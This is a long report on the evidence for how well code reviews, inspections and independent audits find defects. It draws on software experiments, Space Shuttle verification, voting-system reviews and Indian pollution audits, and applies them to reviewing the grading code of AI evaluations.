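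The Pvote review also shows that reviewers benefit from access to a program's authors. In 2013 Wagner published a reconstruction of the altered program as a puzzle for anyone to try. He apologised that readers could not question the authors and acknowledged that this made the review harder. An outside firm that reviews a company's evaluation code without access to the people who wrote it has the same disadvantage.

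### Recall for one reviewer and for a small group

In these experiments, one person reading a short program finds roughly 40% to 60% of its defects on average. The Ibadan students found 39%, and Basili and Selby's code readers found 54%. In the experiment that Littlewood and colleagues used to compare pairs of reviewers, students reading railway signalling programs found between 56% and 59%. Individuals can do far better or worse. The average can also fall well below this range when the program is longer or its defects are harder to find, as it did for the professionals, who found 28% of the defects in the database program.

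Akinola and Osofisan cite earlier research in which inspections found an average of 57% of defects in code and design documents, and other work in which the figure ranged from 20% to 93%. Inspections normally involve several people, so the formula for independent reviewers would predict an average higher than 57%. Inspecting working software may be harder than the task people are given in an experiment, and members of a team may overlook the same defects.

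Based on the signalling data, two people who read the code separately and combine their lists find about 75% of the defects, but the students in that experiment did fairly well on their own. Two reviewers who each find 39%, like the average Ibadan student, would together find about 63% if their misses were independent, and less if some defects are harder to find than others. It is therefore reasonable to expect a pair to find between 50% and 75% of the accidental defects in a few hundred lines of code. A third or fourth reader should raise that figure, but none of these experiments measured by how much.

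## Experiments on how a review is carried out

A manager who wants two reviewers to find more defects can change how they work instead of hiring a third. The manager can tell them what to look for, give them a checklist or questions to answer, decide whether they meet, and choose which file they open first. Researchers have tested most of these choices by giving reviewers different instructions and comparing the defects they found.

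### Telling reviewers what to look for

Telling reviewers to look for security issues is one of the easiest changes to make to a review, and it has one of the largest effects. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a 160-line code change online. The code let new users register for a web service and had two security flaws. It logged sensitive details about the user when the database failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. They gave one group no special instructions and told the other three that they were interested in security issues. Two of these three groups also had a security checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a shorter one with only the seven items relevant to this code.

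| Instructions | People | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Instructing reviewers to focus on security raised their average recall across the two flaws from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times its previous level. The eightfold increase that Braz and colleagues report is in the odds (the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it). Adding a second reviewer without the instruction would raise average recall to 24% at most, and only if the two reviewers never found the same flaw.

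An earlier experiment tested a warning that came after the first review. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the change had an SQL injection flaw, a well-known mistake that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. For the other 66, the change did not check how many vacation days an employee asked to buy, so an employee could enter a negative number and receive money. In the first review, 65% found the SQL flaw and 21% found the vacation flaw. The researchers then told everyone that the change had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 of 28 people found the SQL flaw, raising the total to 81%, and 7 of 52 found the vacation flaw, raising the total to 32%.

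No group reviewed the change a second time without a warning, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. The change also contained an ordinary bug unrelated to security. In the first review 70 people missed it, and none of them reported it in the second. Extra time alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gain, although people looking for a vulnerability may have ignored other bugs.

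The crash bug in the invented grader is more like the vacation flaw than like SQL injection. It has no textbook pattern, and a reviewer has to imagine an input the programmer did not expect. Most people missed the vacation flaw even after the warning, so telling reviewers that "something may be wrong with the scoring" might not be enough.

Reviewers told to look for one kind of defect might also overlook the others. *Less is More* doesn't show whether this happens, because the researchers had tried to remove every fault except the two flaws. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which reviewers could see a colleague's comment about one bug. The comment reminded them of a kind of bug they did not usually look for and did not make them miss other kinds.

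Many reviewers don't think to look for security problems unless told to. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners what they focus on in a review, and only nine mentioned security. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it. A company that asks its reviewers whether they check for false passes may get equally unreliable answers.

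### Checklists, assigned roles and questions

*Less is More* found that checklists made no significant difference once reviewers knew to focus on security, even when the seven-item list pointed them towards both flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points. But *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008) also found no significant improvement in an analysis of 308 inspections, and Akinola and Osofisan found none among their students. However, Braz and colleagues cite an experiment in which undergraduates with a checklist found more defects and made half as many false reports.

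Methods that give each reviewer a different job have done better. Porter and Votta's *What Makes Inspections Work?* summarises an experiment with 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers in teams of three. Each team inspected two requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Some reviewers had no particular method, some had a checklist, and some had a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of defect. Each member of a scenario team had a different scenario. Reviewers with scenarios found more of the defects that their scenarios targeted and no fewer of the others. Reviewers with checklists did no better than those with no particular method.

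Perspective-based reading assigns each reviewer a role, so one might read the code as a tester and another as its future maintainer. In a comparison at a company, teams reviewing code this way found more distinct defects than teams using checklists, with less effort per defect. The comparison was a quasi-experiment, meaning the researchers did not fully control who used which method, but they repeated it and combined the results.

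These findings fit the theory that two reviewers with different strengths find more defects than two who work the same way. They may also explain why an ordinary checklist adds so little, since it has every reviewer look in the same places.

David Parnas and David Weiss proposed a more demanding method, the active design review, in which reviewers have to answer questions about the work. A reviewer can quickly say yes to "Does the grader handle crashes correctly?", but to answer "What does the grader record if the test program crashes before it runs any tests?" they have to find the relevant lines and work out what they do. In *Less is More*, reviewers answered each checklist item with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", which they could do without working anything out. This might partly explain why the checklists failed, though the experiment did not test it.

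The argument for active reviews is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Porter and colleagues noted in 1997 that supporters of active reviews and similar methods had not shown by experiment that these methods work better. Their own experiment at Lucent used one feature of the methods, replacing one large review with two smaller ones. This did not increase the number of defects found, but the reviewers had no special questions or roles. If active reviews do find more defects, the questions and specialisation are probably the reason, and splitting a review without them is unlikely to help.

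### Meetings and separate reading

In a traditional inspection, reviewers read the code alone and then meet to discuss it. Supporters of meetings argue that a group notices defects its members would miss on their own. Records differ on how often this happens. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues report in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* that in 20 design inspections at AT&T, only about 5% of the faults were first found at the meeting. In the code inspections at Lucent, the figure was 30%.

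Finding many new defects at a meeting doesn't show that discussion helps, because the meeting also gives everyone a second look at the code. McCarthy and colleagues checked the notes from the code inspections and found that only 30% of the new defects came out of a discussion visible in the notes. Some developers also said they used the first stage only to get to know the code and waited until the meeting to look for defects.

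To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave teams of three the requirements documents for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control, which contained 42 and 26 known faults respectively. Every team worked in two stages of up to two and a half hours each. Some teams read the documents to prepare and then searched for faults at a meeting, others searched alone and then met, and a third group searched alone twice and never met. Porter and Votta report the results for 21 graduate students and 27 professionals. The teams that never met found the most faults, because their second stage turned up more new ones than the meetings did.

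Meetings can also lose defects when a group talks one of its members out of a correct report. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared the reports of 31 teams before and after they met. On average, teams dropped more real defects from their members' combined lists than they added during the meeting.

However, someone has to sort through the issues that reviewers report when they read alone. At Lucent, only 13% of these were defects that affected how the program worked, and many of the rest concerned style. Teams threw out about a quarter of the issues in meetings, and teams of four threw out more than teams of two. Porter and colleagues suspected that some of the discarded issues were real. A company can get most of the benefit by collecting the separate lists first and then checking every report against the code. Both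 comparisons that favour separate reading used requirements documents, so the result may be weaker for code.

### Reviewers compared with process

In the Lucent experiment, inspections with two reviewers found more defects than inspections with one, but inspections with four found no more than those with two did. According to Porter and Votta, the size of the code, its function and the people who reviewed it explained 50% of the variation in the number of defects found. Differences in process (the number of reviewers, the number of sessions and the timing of repairs) together explained 3%.

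The 50% comes from a statistical model that includes the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether either of two particular developers was on the team. Different programmers wrote different parts of the compiler, so some of the 50% probably reflects how many defects each of them left in the code. The figure therefore does not show that choosing good reviewers matters far more than choosing a good process.

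Reviewers still differed clearly. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* describes some who raised few issues of any kind and others who raised many that their colleagues then rejected. The 3% covers only how the company organised its inspections. Every reviewer read without a checklist or an assigned role, so the figure isn't evidence against scenarios or targeted instructions. Porter and colleagues concluded that better ways of finding defects would help more than further reorganisation.

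### File order

Most review tools list files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether a file's position affects the review by asking 106 people to review a change with five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. They put one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at exactly level 2. Of the people who reviewed its file first, 34 of 56 (61%) found the defect, compared with only 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which let the program run on into the wrong case. The share of people who found it fell from 52% when its file came first to 43% when it came last, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

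Fifty people found exactly one of the two defects, and 34 of them found the one in the first file. A split that uneven would be unlikely if the file's position made no difference. Participants also had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.1 minutes for the last. About three quarters of participants nevertheless said that position had not affected whether they found the defects.

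The same pattern appeared in 138 open-source Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer review comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and for test files, which often come late in the alphabet. Comments are only a rough measure of how well people review, but their agreement with the experiment makes a real effect more likely.

### Size of the change and reading speed

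The best-known figures on reading speed come from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. Based on reviews at Cisco, it recommends reading no more than 400 lines at a time, at fewer than 500 lines an hour. SmartBear has a commercial interest in frequent, short reviews because they are hard to organise without a tool. The reviews were also ordinary work, and nobody assigned the reviewers a speed, so fast reviewers may have found fewer defects because they had simpler code to read.

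The Lucent data have a similar problem. Reviewers who spent longer preparing found somewhat more defects, with a correlation of 0.26. But Porter and colleagues point out that finding defects also takes time, which may partly explain the longer preparation, so they left preparation time out of their model. Lucent's custom was to cover about 300 lines in no more than two hours, and the experiment did not compare this with other speeds.

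The evidence on size is just as indirect, such as the professionals' low recall on Basili and Selby's longest program. The file-order experiment gives another reason to keep changes small, because attention had already dropped by the fifth short file. But small changes have a drawback for evaluation code, because a fault like the crash bug may not be visible in the changed lines alone.

### A review brief for a 300-line grader

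Suppose the invented two-line grader has grown to 300 lines in four files. One file runs the tests in a sandbox, one reads the test program's output, one decides between pass and fail, and one averages the results. Two people who did not write the code will review it. Before they start, the author writes down the properties that the grader must have:

1. It records a pass only if every required test ran and passed.
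2. A crash, a timeout or an empty output never counts as a pass.
3. If the sandbox itself breaks, the grader records an error and does not count it as the model's mistake.
4. The model's answer cannot change the tests or the record of their results.
5. Any repair that meets the written scoring rule passes, even if it differs from the reference solution.
6. Every task counts exactly once in the average.

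The first reviewer looks mainly for false passes and answers these questions in writing, with line numbers:

- Which paths through the code end in a pass, and what must have happened on each of them?
- What does the test program print if it stops before running any tests, and what does the grader then record?
- Which files can the model's answer change, and does the grader read any of them afterwards?

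The second reviewer looks mainly for false fails and errors in the average:

- What correct repair could this grader reject?
- What does the grader record if the sandbox fails to start, or if a test runs out of time?
- If 200 tasks go in and three produce no result, what number does the program divide by?

The second question for the first reviewer is aimed at the crash bug. To answer it, the reviewer has to read the test program's documentation or make the program crash. Both reviewers also report any other defect they notice.

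Nobody has tested this brief as a whole, and the support for its parts varies:

| Instruction | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warn both reviewers that the grader may pass wrong answers or fail right ones | Evidence | Two experiments, both with security flaws |
| Write down the required properties first | Extrapolation | Reviewers need to know what the team intended |
| Answer specific questions in writing | Extrapolation | Parnas and Weiss's argument for active reviews |
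| Give the two reviewers different questions | Evidence | Experiments with scenarios and perspective-based reading |
| Start the first reviewer on the file that decides between pass and fail | Evidence | A clear effect of file order for one of two defects |
| Start the second reviewer on the file that averages the results | Extrapolation | A different order should spread attention more evenly |
| Allow two hours for the first reading | Extrapolation | Lucent's custom |
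| Have each reviewer spend another hour alone on a later day, instead of meeting to search for defects | Evidence | An experiment with requirements documents; the length and the delay are guesses |
| Combine the lists before anyone discusses them | Evidence | The 31 teams whose meetings lost defects |
| Reject a report only after checking what the code does | Extrapolation | Groups sometimes discard correct reports |
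| Leave out comments on style | Extrapolation | Most issues at Lucent did not affect how the program worked |

Together, the two reviewers spend six hours reading. If they then take half an hour to go through the combined list with the author, the total is seven and a half person-hours. The median inspection at Lucent took 22 person-hours per thousand lines, or about six and a half person-hours for code of this length.

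## Review records from safety-critical and other working software

Experiments with known defects use short programs and reviewers who have little at stake. Space agencies, software companies and election officials have kept records of reviews that lasted weeks or years, on code that flew spacecraft or counted votes. The defects in this code were real mistakes, so the records show what reviewers find in practice. But the total number of defects in working software is unknown, so any percentage from these records is a share of the defects that somebody eventually found.

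Records are also a poor basis for comparing reviewed code with unreviewed code, because managers tend to send reviewers the code they worry about. Suppose a harness has a complicated grader with 40 defects and a simple logging module with 5. Reviewers find 24 of the grader's defects, and nobody reviews the logging module. Users then report the remaining 16 defects in the grader and the 5 in the logging module. Someone comparing those reports would conclude that review makes code worse, although it removed 60% of the grader's defects.

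### What Fagan's 82% measures

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan reported the well-known result that formal inspections found 82% of the errors in a program. Two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote the 4,439-statement program. Groups of three to five people inspected the design and then the code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Early testing found another 8 per thousand, and acceptance testing and the first six months of use revealed no more.

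The 82% is therefore 38 of the 46 known errors per thousand statements after six months. If another 8 per thousand had stayed hidden, the true share would be 70%. The figure also combines design and code inspections, so it does not measure the share of coding errors found by reading code.

Six months without a complaint is better evidence that few defects remain in an insurer's program than in an evaluation harness, whose users have no known correct score to compare with. A company that calculated the same percentage for a harness would probably overestimate the share of defects its inspectors caught, because few of the ones they missed would ever be found.

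Fagan's other main result comes from IBM, where 13 programmers coded part of a large operating system. In later testing, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code reviewed in walk-throughs, a less formal kind of group review. The 38% compares two kinds of review, so it is not the share of errors that inspection caught. The comparison used only one sample of each, so some of the difference may come from the code or the programmers.

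Fagan's inspections were only partly independent. He advised companies to choose a moderator from an unrelated project, but the designer and the programmer were also on the team. The inspections also took a lot of time. At his rates for systems code, four people spend about 59 person-hours preparing and meeting for every thousand lines, compared with a median of 22 at Lucent. The Aetna inspectors worked much faster, at more than 500 statements an hour, which is above the limit SmartBear recommends. They still found most of the known errors, so the limit may not matter much for simple business code.

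### The Space Shuttle's flight software

IBM also wrote the Space Shuttle's main flight software, and its figures for that software were higher still. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports that, by IBM's own measurements, its internal checks found about 80% of errors before IBM built each new version and 98% before it released that version. These are again shares of the known errors, and the checks included testing as well as inspections.

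Few organisations could afford the same effort. NASA was spending well over $100 million a year, or about $170 per line, to maintain and upgrade about 590,000 lines of flight software, according to the National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992). Even so, 16 errors that could have destroyed a Shuttle or killed its crew had turned up in released versions since 1981. Eight were in code that flew, but none of those eight occurred in flight.

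According to the 1993 report, the developers' inspectors mostly compared two descriptions of the same module, such as its requirements and its design. They generally did not ask whether the requirements were right, and they paid little attention to what would happen after a hardware failure or a crew mistake. Herbert Hecht, who studied errors in two releases for NASA, found that rare conditions were the leading cause of problems in late testing. He thought that handling these conditions better could have prevented more than half of all failures and more than two thirds of the most severe ones.

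The crash bug in the invented grader appears only under a rare condition. An inspector who compared the code with a written rule such as "pass the answer if no test fails" would find that the two match. The mistake is in the rule, which doesn't account for the case where no test runs.

When someone found an error that IBM had missed, IBM searched the rest of the software for similar errors and, where appropriate, changed its reviews to catch that type in future. A small team could do the same with little extra work.

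### NASA's independent checkers

In 1988, two years after the Challenger accident, a National Research Council committee pointed out that IBM was doing the "independent" checking of software it had written. NASA then gave the job to another company, Intermetrics. Its staff assessed proposed changes, looked for errors in the software, and had a say on the board that approved changes.

NASA planned to end independent checking of the Shuttle's software in 1992 to save $3.2 million a year, and asked a new committee whether the checking was still necessary. Nancy Leveson, of the Knight and Leveson experiment, chaired the committee. Its 1992 report credits Intermetrics and a subcontractor with 37 error reports since 1988. Twelve of these described errors that could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. The committee concluded that NASA should keep independent checking because the normal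 process was not adequate without it.

Four of the twelve errors involved the interaction between IBM's main software and Rockwell's backup software. One of the four could have shut down all the main engines. Each developer had concentrated on its own program, so both could miss errors in how the two programs interacted. A harness can have similar gaps if one person writes the sandbox, another writes the grader, and an outside company hosts the model.

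At $3.2 million a year, four years of checking cost about $13 million, or just over $1 million for each of the twelve errors. The true cost was probably higher, because the team shrank from 40 people to 24 by 1992. But a replacement Shuttle cost about $2 billion, so preventing a single loss would have saved far more than the checking cost.

The 37 reports don't show how many errors the checkers missed, or how many of the twelve the developers would have found later by themselves. They also leave out problems that the checkers and developers settled in conversation before anyone wrote a report. NASA had asked the committee not to evaluate the contractors' performance.

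The checkers came close to finding one error that caused trouble in flight. In May 1992 the crew of Endeavour nearly had to abandon the rescue of a satellite because a navigation routine could not reach a solution. The routine compared numbers stored at different precisions. Intermetrics had already built a tool to find mismatches of this kind and had identified more than 3,400 places where the main software assigned a value of one precision to a variable of another. To save money, the Shuttle programme limited the detailed investigation to safety-critical functions, which did not include this routine. The committee thought that Intermetrics might well have found the error if it had been allowed to continue.

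### The missing comparison group

In *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory compared two flight dynamics projects that had independent checking with two similar past projects that did not. The checking improved neither the process nor the product. But with only two projects in each group, ordinary differences between teams could easily hide a moderate benefit or create the appearance of one.

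NASA's later programme offers no better comparison. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014) explains that NASA chooses projects for review that are most likely to fail and where failure would have the worst consequences. If those projects still had more defects than others after review, that would not show whether the review had worked.

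In 2014, NASA selected 17 projects for checking but had enough money for only 13. The four unfunded projects would be a better comparison group than ordinary projects because they had met the same criteria, but the Inspector General was examining how NASA spent the programme's money and did not compare defects in the two groups. About a third of the $37.5 million budget for 2013 went on running the facility and the programme, and the rest paid for the checking.

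The selection may also have been less systematic in earlier years. SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003) summarises an audit that found NASA had not made sure all relevant projects were assessed for independent checking.

The Shuttle record is therefore good evidence that an independent team can find dangerous errors after a careful developer has checked the code. It does not show what share of the errors such a team finds, and the direct comparisons are too small to show how much independent checking adds.

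### Voting machines that had passed federal testing

In 2007, California's Secretary of State ordered a review of the electronic voting systems certified for use in the state. All of them had passed federal testing by laboratories that the vendors paid. Matt Bishop and David Wagner, who had also helped run the Pvote review, recruited the experts. Bishop and Wagner (2007) report in *Risks of E-voting* that the teams found serious security flaws in all three vendors' systems.

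Many of the flaws were elementary. One program "encrypted" a password by adding three letters to the end, and one manufacturer used its own name as a password that users could not change. An attacker could also write malicious code that spread from one machine to the rest of a county. On some systems, a voter could plant such code in under a minute while voting.

The reviewers had the equipment, the source code and all the technical information that the state held, whereas vendors had often cited the confidentiality of their code when others asked for an independent review. The reviewers' task also differed from checking that a machine counts votes correctly. Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues (2007), in *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System*, stress that the unsecured network connections they found were deliberate features, not bugs. An attacker could use these connections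 in ways that Hart never intended, but a tester who only checked whether they worked would have passed them.

Even with this access, Inguva and colleagues did not have time to test one attack from start to finish. They described how an attacker could start from one polling-place device and reprogram every such device in a county, but they tested only some of the steps.

The review shows that a system can be certified despite serious and fairly obvious defects. The three systems had similar flaws, which makes it unlikely that the federal testers had just been unlucky with one vendor. The review does not give a recall figure for the federal testers or for the experts who later reviewed the systems.

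### The Voatz reviews

Voatz, a company that makes a mobile voting app, had commissioned or undergone four security assessments before the security firm Trail of Bits examined its system in early 2020. Researchers at MIT had also studied the app on their own initiative. Edwards, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Voatz Security Assessment*, describe what each group examined and found:

| Reviewers | What they examined | Source code | Findings |
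|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed security firm, July 2018 | Mobile apps | Apparently none | 4, all of low severity |
| TLDR Security, October 2018 | Architecture, cloud settings, company security | Only the blockchain programs | 11, of which 4 were of high severity |
| ShiftState Security, December 2018 | Voatz's practices during an election | None | Poor logging, unmanaged servers, openings for denial of service |
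| US Department of Homeland Security, October 2019 | Servers and logs, for signs of a break-in | None | Weak account and software controls, but no break-in |
| MIT researchers, February 2020 | Android app | None | 6 vulnerabilities |
| Trail of Bits, February 2020 | Apps, main server, administration website | 168,000 lines | 48 technical findings, of which 16 were of high severity |

Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020) lists another 31 findings about the system's architecture and operation, for a total of 79. The four earlier assessments can't be said to have missed all 79, because as far as Trail of Bits knew, none of them had been asked to look for flaws in the main server, and the Department of Homeland Security was looking for intruders rather than defects.

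The fairest comparison is between the July 2018 firm and the MIT researchers, because both examined the mobile software, apparently without source code. The firm reported four minor problems with settings such as the password policy. The MIT researchers worked out how the app communicated with its server and built an imitation server to test it. They found that someone watching the network could tell how a person had voted from the size of the encrypted message, and that an attacker with access to the phone's storage could easily crack the app's PIN.

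Voatz dismissed the MIT report because the researchers had used an old version of the app and had never connected to the real servers. Trail of Bits, which could see the server code, confirmed the vulnerabilities, including some that the researchers could only guess at. The app had changed between the two reviews, and the MIT researchers may have spent much longer on it, so skill may not explain all of the difference. But the comparison shows that lack of source code can't fully explain why the first review found so little.

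Trail of Bits had five engineers and twelve person-weeks to review Voatz's code, so each engineer had to read almost 3,000 lines a day to look at everything once. Voatz did not provide a server for testing until the second-to-last scheduled day, and never provided the code for its audit website. In the third week, the engineers discovered that someone had deleted 883 files from the server code just before Voatz delivered it. Most held data for setting up databases, but some contained documentation that would have helped earlier. Edwards and colleagues expected that other vulnerabilities remained.

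An AI company could similarly say that four outside groups had reviewed its evaluations when none had read the grader. To judge such a claim, a reader would need to know which code each group received, how much time it had, and what the company asked it to look for.

### Everyday review and later defects

Change-based code review is only partly meant to find defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) cites studies suggesting that reviewers' focus has shifted from finding defects early to discussing problems and sharing knowledge. At Lucent, most of the issues inspectors raised did not affect how the program worked. A long list of comments is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has looked hard for defects.

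Researchers have tried to measure the benefit of review by checking whether parts of a program that were reviewed more had fewer defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues found such a link in several open-source projects, including Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. They looked at how much of the code had been reviewed and how actively reviewers took part.

Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and then applied it to Google's Chrome browser. Their review measures included counts of changes that only their author had approved, changes that nobody had discussed, and reviews that went faster than 200 lines an hour. The link between these measures and later defects differed from one release to the next and depended on which variables the researchers included. Models that left out the review measures predicted later defects as well or better. The number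 of earlier defects, the size of the code and who had written it predicted later defects more reliably.

The researchers then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other, and found no direct connection between review and later defects. Changes without discussion were more common in files that already had many defects, and those files later had more defects. As with the invented grader and logging module, the code's history affects both how people review it and how many defects appear later. The researchers discussed their results with McIntosh, who agreed that review measures probably add little to the usual predictors.

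Chrome requires a review of every change, so the analysis could only compare different amounts and styles of review, and it doesn't show that code review fails to find defects. Having any review at all may matter a great deal, even if an extra comment or reviewer matters little. But a company can't assume that its evaluation code is sound just because every change was approved and discussed.

### Security defects in Chromium OS

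Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system. They searched about 405,000 reviews for comments with security-related words, read the promising ones, and found 516 reviews that had caught a security defect. To find reviews that had missed one, they traced 239 security defects that developers had fixed later back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

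Together these make 890 reviews, of which 58% caught the defect, but 58% is not the reviewers' recall. The researchers collected the two groups in different ways, and a more thorough search for either one would have changed the percentage. The differences between the groups are more informative, beginning with the types of defect:

| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
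|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource, such as memory, after use | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, for example of how much memory is needed | 65 | 17 |
| Failure to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Poor control of who has access | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
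| Failure to verify that data is genuine | 0 | 13 |

Reviewers mostly caught defects they could recognise from a few lines of code, and tended to miss those that required running the program or understanding a larger part of it. The crash bug is the second kind, because the grader accepts the test program's output without checking that any tests ran.

The method probably exaggerates this pattern. The search words included the names of dangerous functions, so reviews that caught those functions were easy to find. If a reviewer overlooked one and nobody later reported a security problem, the data would not include the miss. Still, the contrast is very large, and it agrees with the Shuttle committee's findings about rare conditions and errors between programs.

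In Paul and colleagues' study, the best predictor of whether reviewers caught a defect was the number of directories the change affected. Reviewers were more likely to miss defects in changes that affected more directories. The odds of catching a defect were about 4.6 times as high when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers are more suspicious of code that has already gone wrong. Reviews that took longer were more successful, although the study measured the time from submission to decision, not the time spent reading.

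Reviewers also did better if they had taken part in a large share of a file's earlier reviews, or had often exchanged reviews with the author. But those who had done the most reviews overall were slightly more likely to miss defects. The researchers suggest that busy reviewers may be tired or hurried. Projects may also give their busiest reviewers the hardest changes.

The number of reviewers made no significant difference. This fits the Lucent result on team size, but it is weaker evidence because nobody assigned the reviewers at random. If difficult changes attract more reviewers, the benefit of an extra reviewer could fail to show up in the data.

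### Research code written quickly by small teams

A lot of evaluation code is more like Voatz's code than the Space Shuttle's. Edwards and colleagues describe the Voatz code as intelligible and free of almost all common security mistakes. But they also say it was developed quickly over years and had too few tests and too little documentation. Its developers wrote rules for particular elections directly into the program, much as a researcher might add a special case for one benchmark to a grader.

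A first outside review of AI evaluation and monitoring code will probably find defects quickly. Trail of Bits made four technical findings per person-week when it reviewed Voatz. The Shuttle's independent checkers produced about one error report for every three or four person-years, on software that others had already inspected and tested. The two counts are not equivalent, since many of the Voatz findings were minor, but the gap is far too large for that alone to explain it. A company that has never had its graders reviewed probably won't have to pay a million dollars for each serious defect.

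The high percentages from Aetna and IBM are much less likely to carry over to AI evaluation and monitoring code. Inspectors at those companies could compare the code with written designs or requirements, and small research teams often have neither. These teams may also change their code every week, while NASA released a new version of the Shuttle software about once a year and changed about 5% of the lines in each of the two latest. A review of fast-changing code can become out of date, but its findings can also hold through many versions. Voatz objected that the MIT researchers had studied an app at least 27 versions old, but Trail of Bits found only two minor security-related changes since that version, and neither affected the MIT findings.

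The types of defect that reviewers miss should carry over best, because they depend on what someone can see in a few lines of code, not on the organisation's size. In a harness, these would include unchecked output from another program, crashes and timeouts, and wrong assumptions about the sandbox or the company that hosts the model. Running the harness with a deliberately broken answer is more likely to reveal them than having another colleague read the same change.

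The advantage of familiarity is harder to apply to AI code. IBM estimated that new employees needed at least two years to understand the Shuttle software, and Intermetrics' checkers had worked on Shuttle systems for an average of nearly seven years. An outsider could learn an evaluation harness of a few thousand lines in days, especially with help from its developers, so an independent reviewer should be at much less of a disadvantage there. A short outside review of a large training system with reward code in many environments would have more of the difficulties that Trail of Bits had.

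Small teams also need time to repair what reviewers find. Fagan made the moderator responsible for checking that the programmers had dealt with every error, and called for a full second inspection if they had reworked more than 5% of the material. When Trail of Bits checked Voatz's repairs in late February 2020, the company had fixed 8 of the 48 technical problems, partly fixed 6 and left 34 unfixed.

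## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires a firm to review its evaluation code also decides whether to hire that firm again. If the firm reports that a grader is broken, the company has to repair it, rerun its tests and perhaps withdraw a published score. A firm that finds nothing causes much less trouble. Reviewers who want repeat business therefore have a reason to look less carefully or describe defects more mildly, even if nobody asks them to.

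IEEE's definition of financial independence addresses this pressure but doesn't measure its effect. The best measurement comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and then checked the auditors' figures.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

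Pollution audits were priced so low that many auditors appeared not to be doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The visits and laboratory tests for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

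The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
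3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

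Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check their readings. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney gases. In the repeat measurements, 41% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings were within the limits, and the auditors had wrongly reported another 29% as compliant.

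The new system cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported a reading as within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change.

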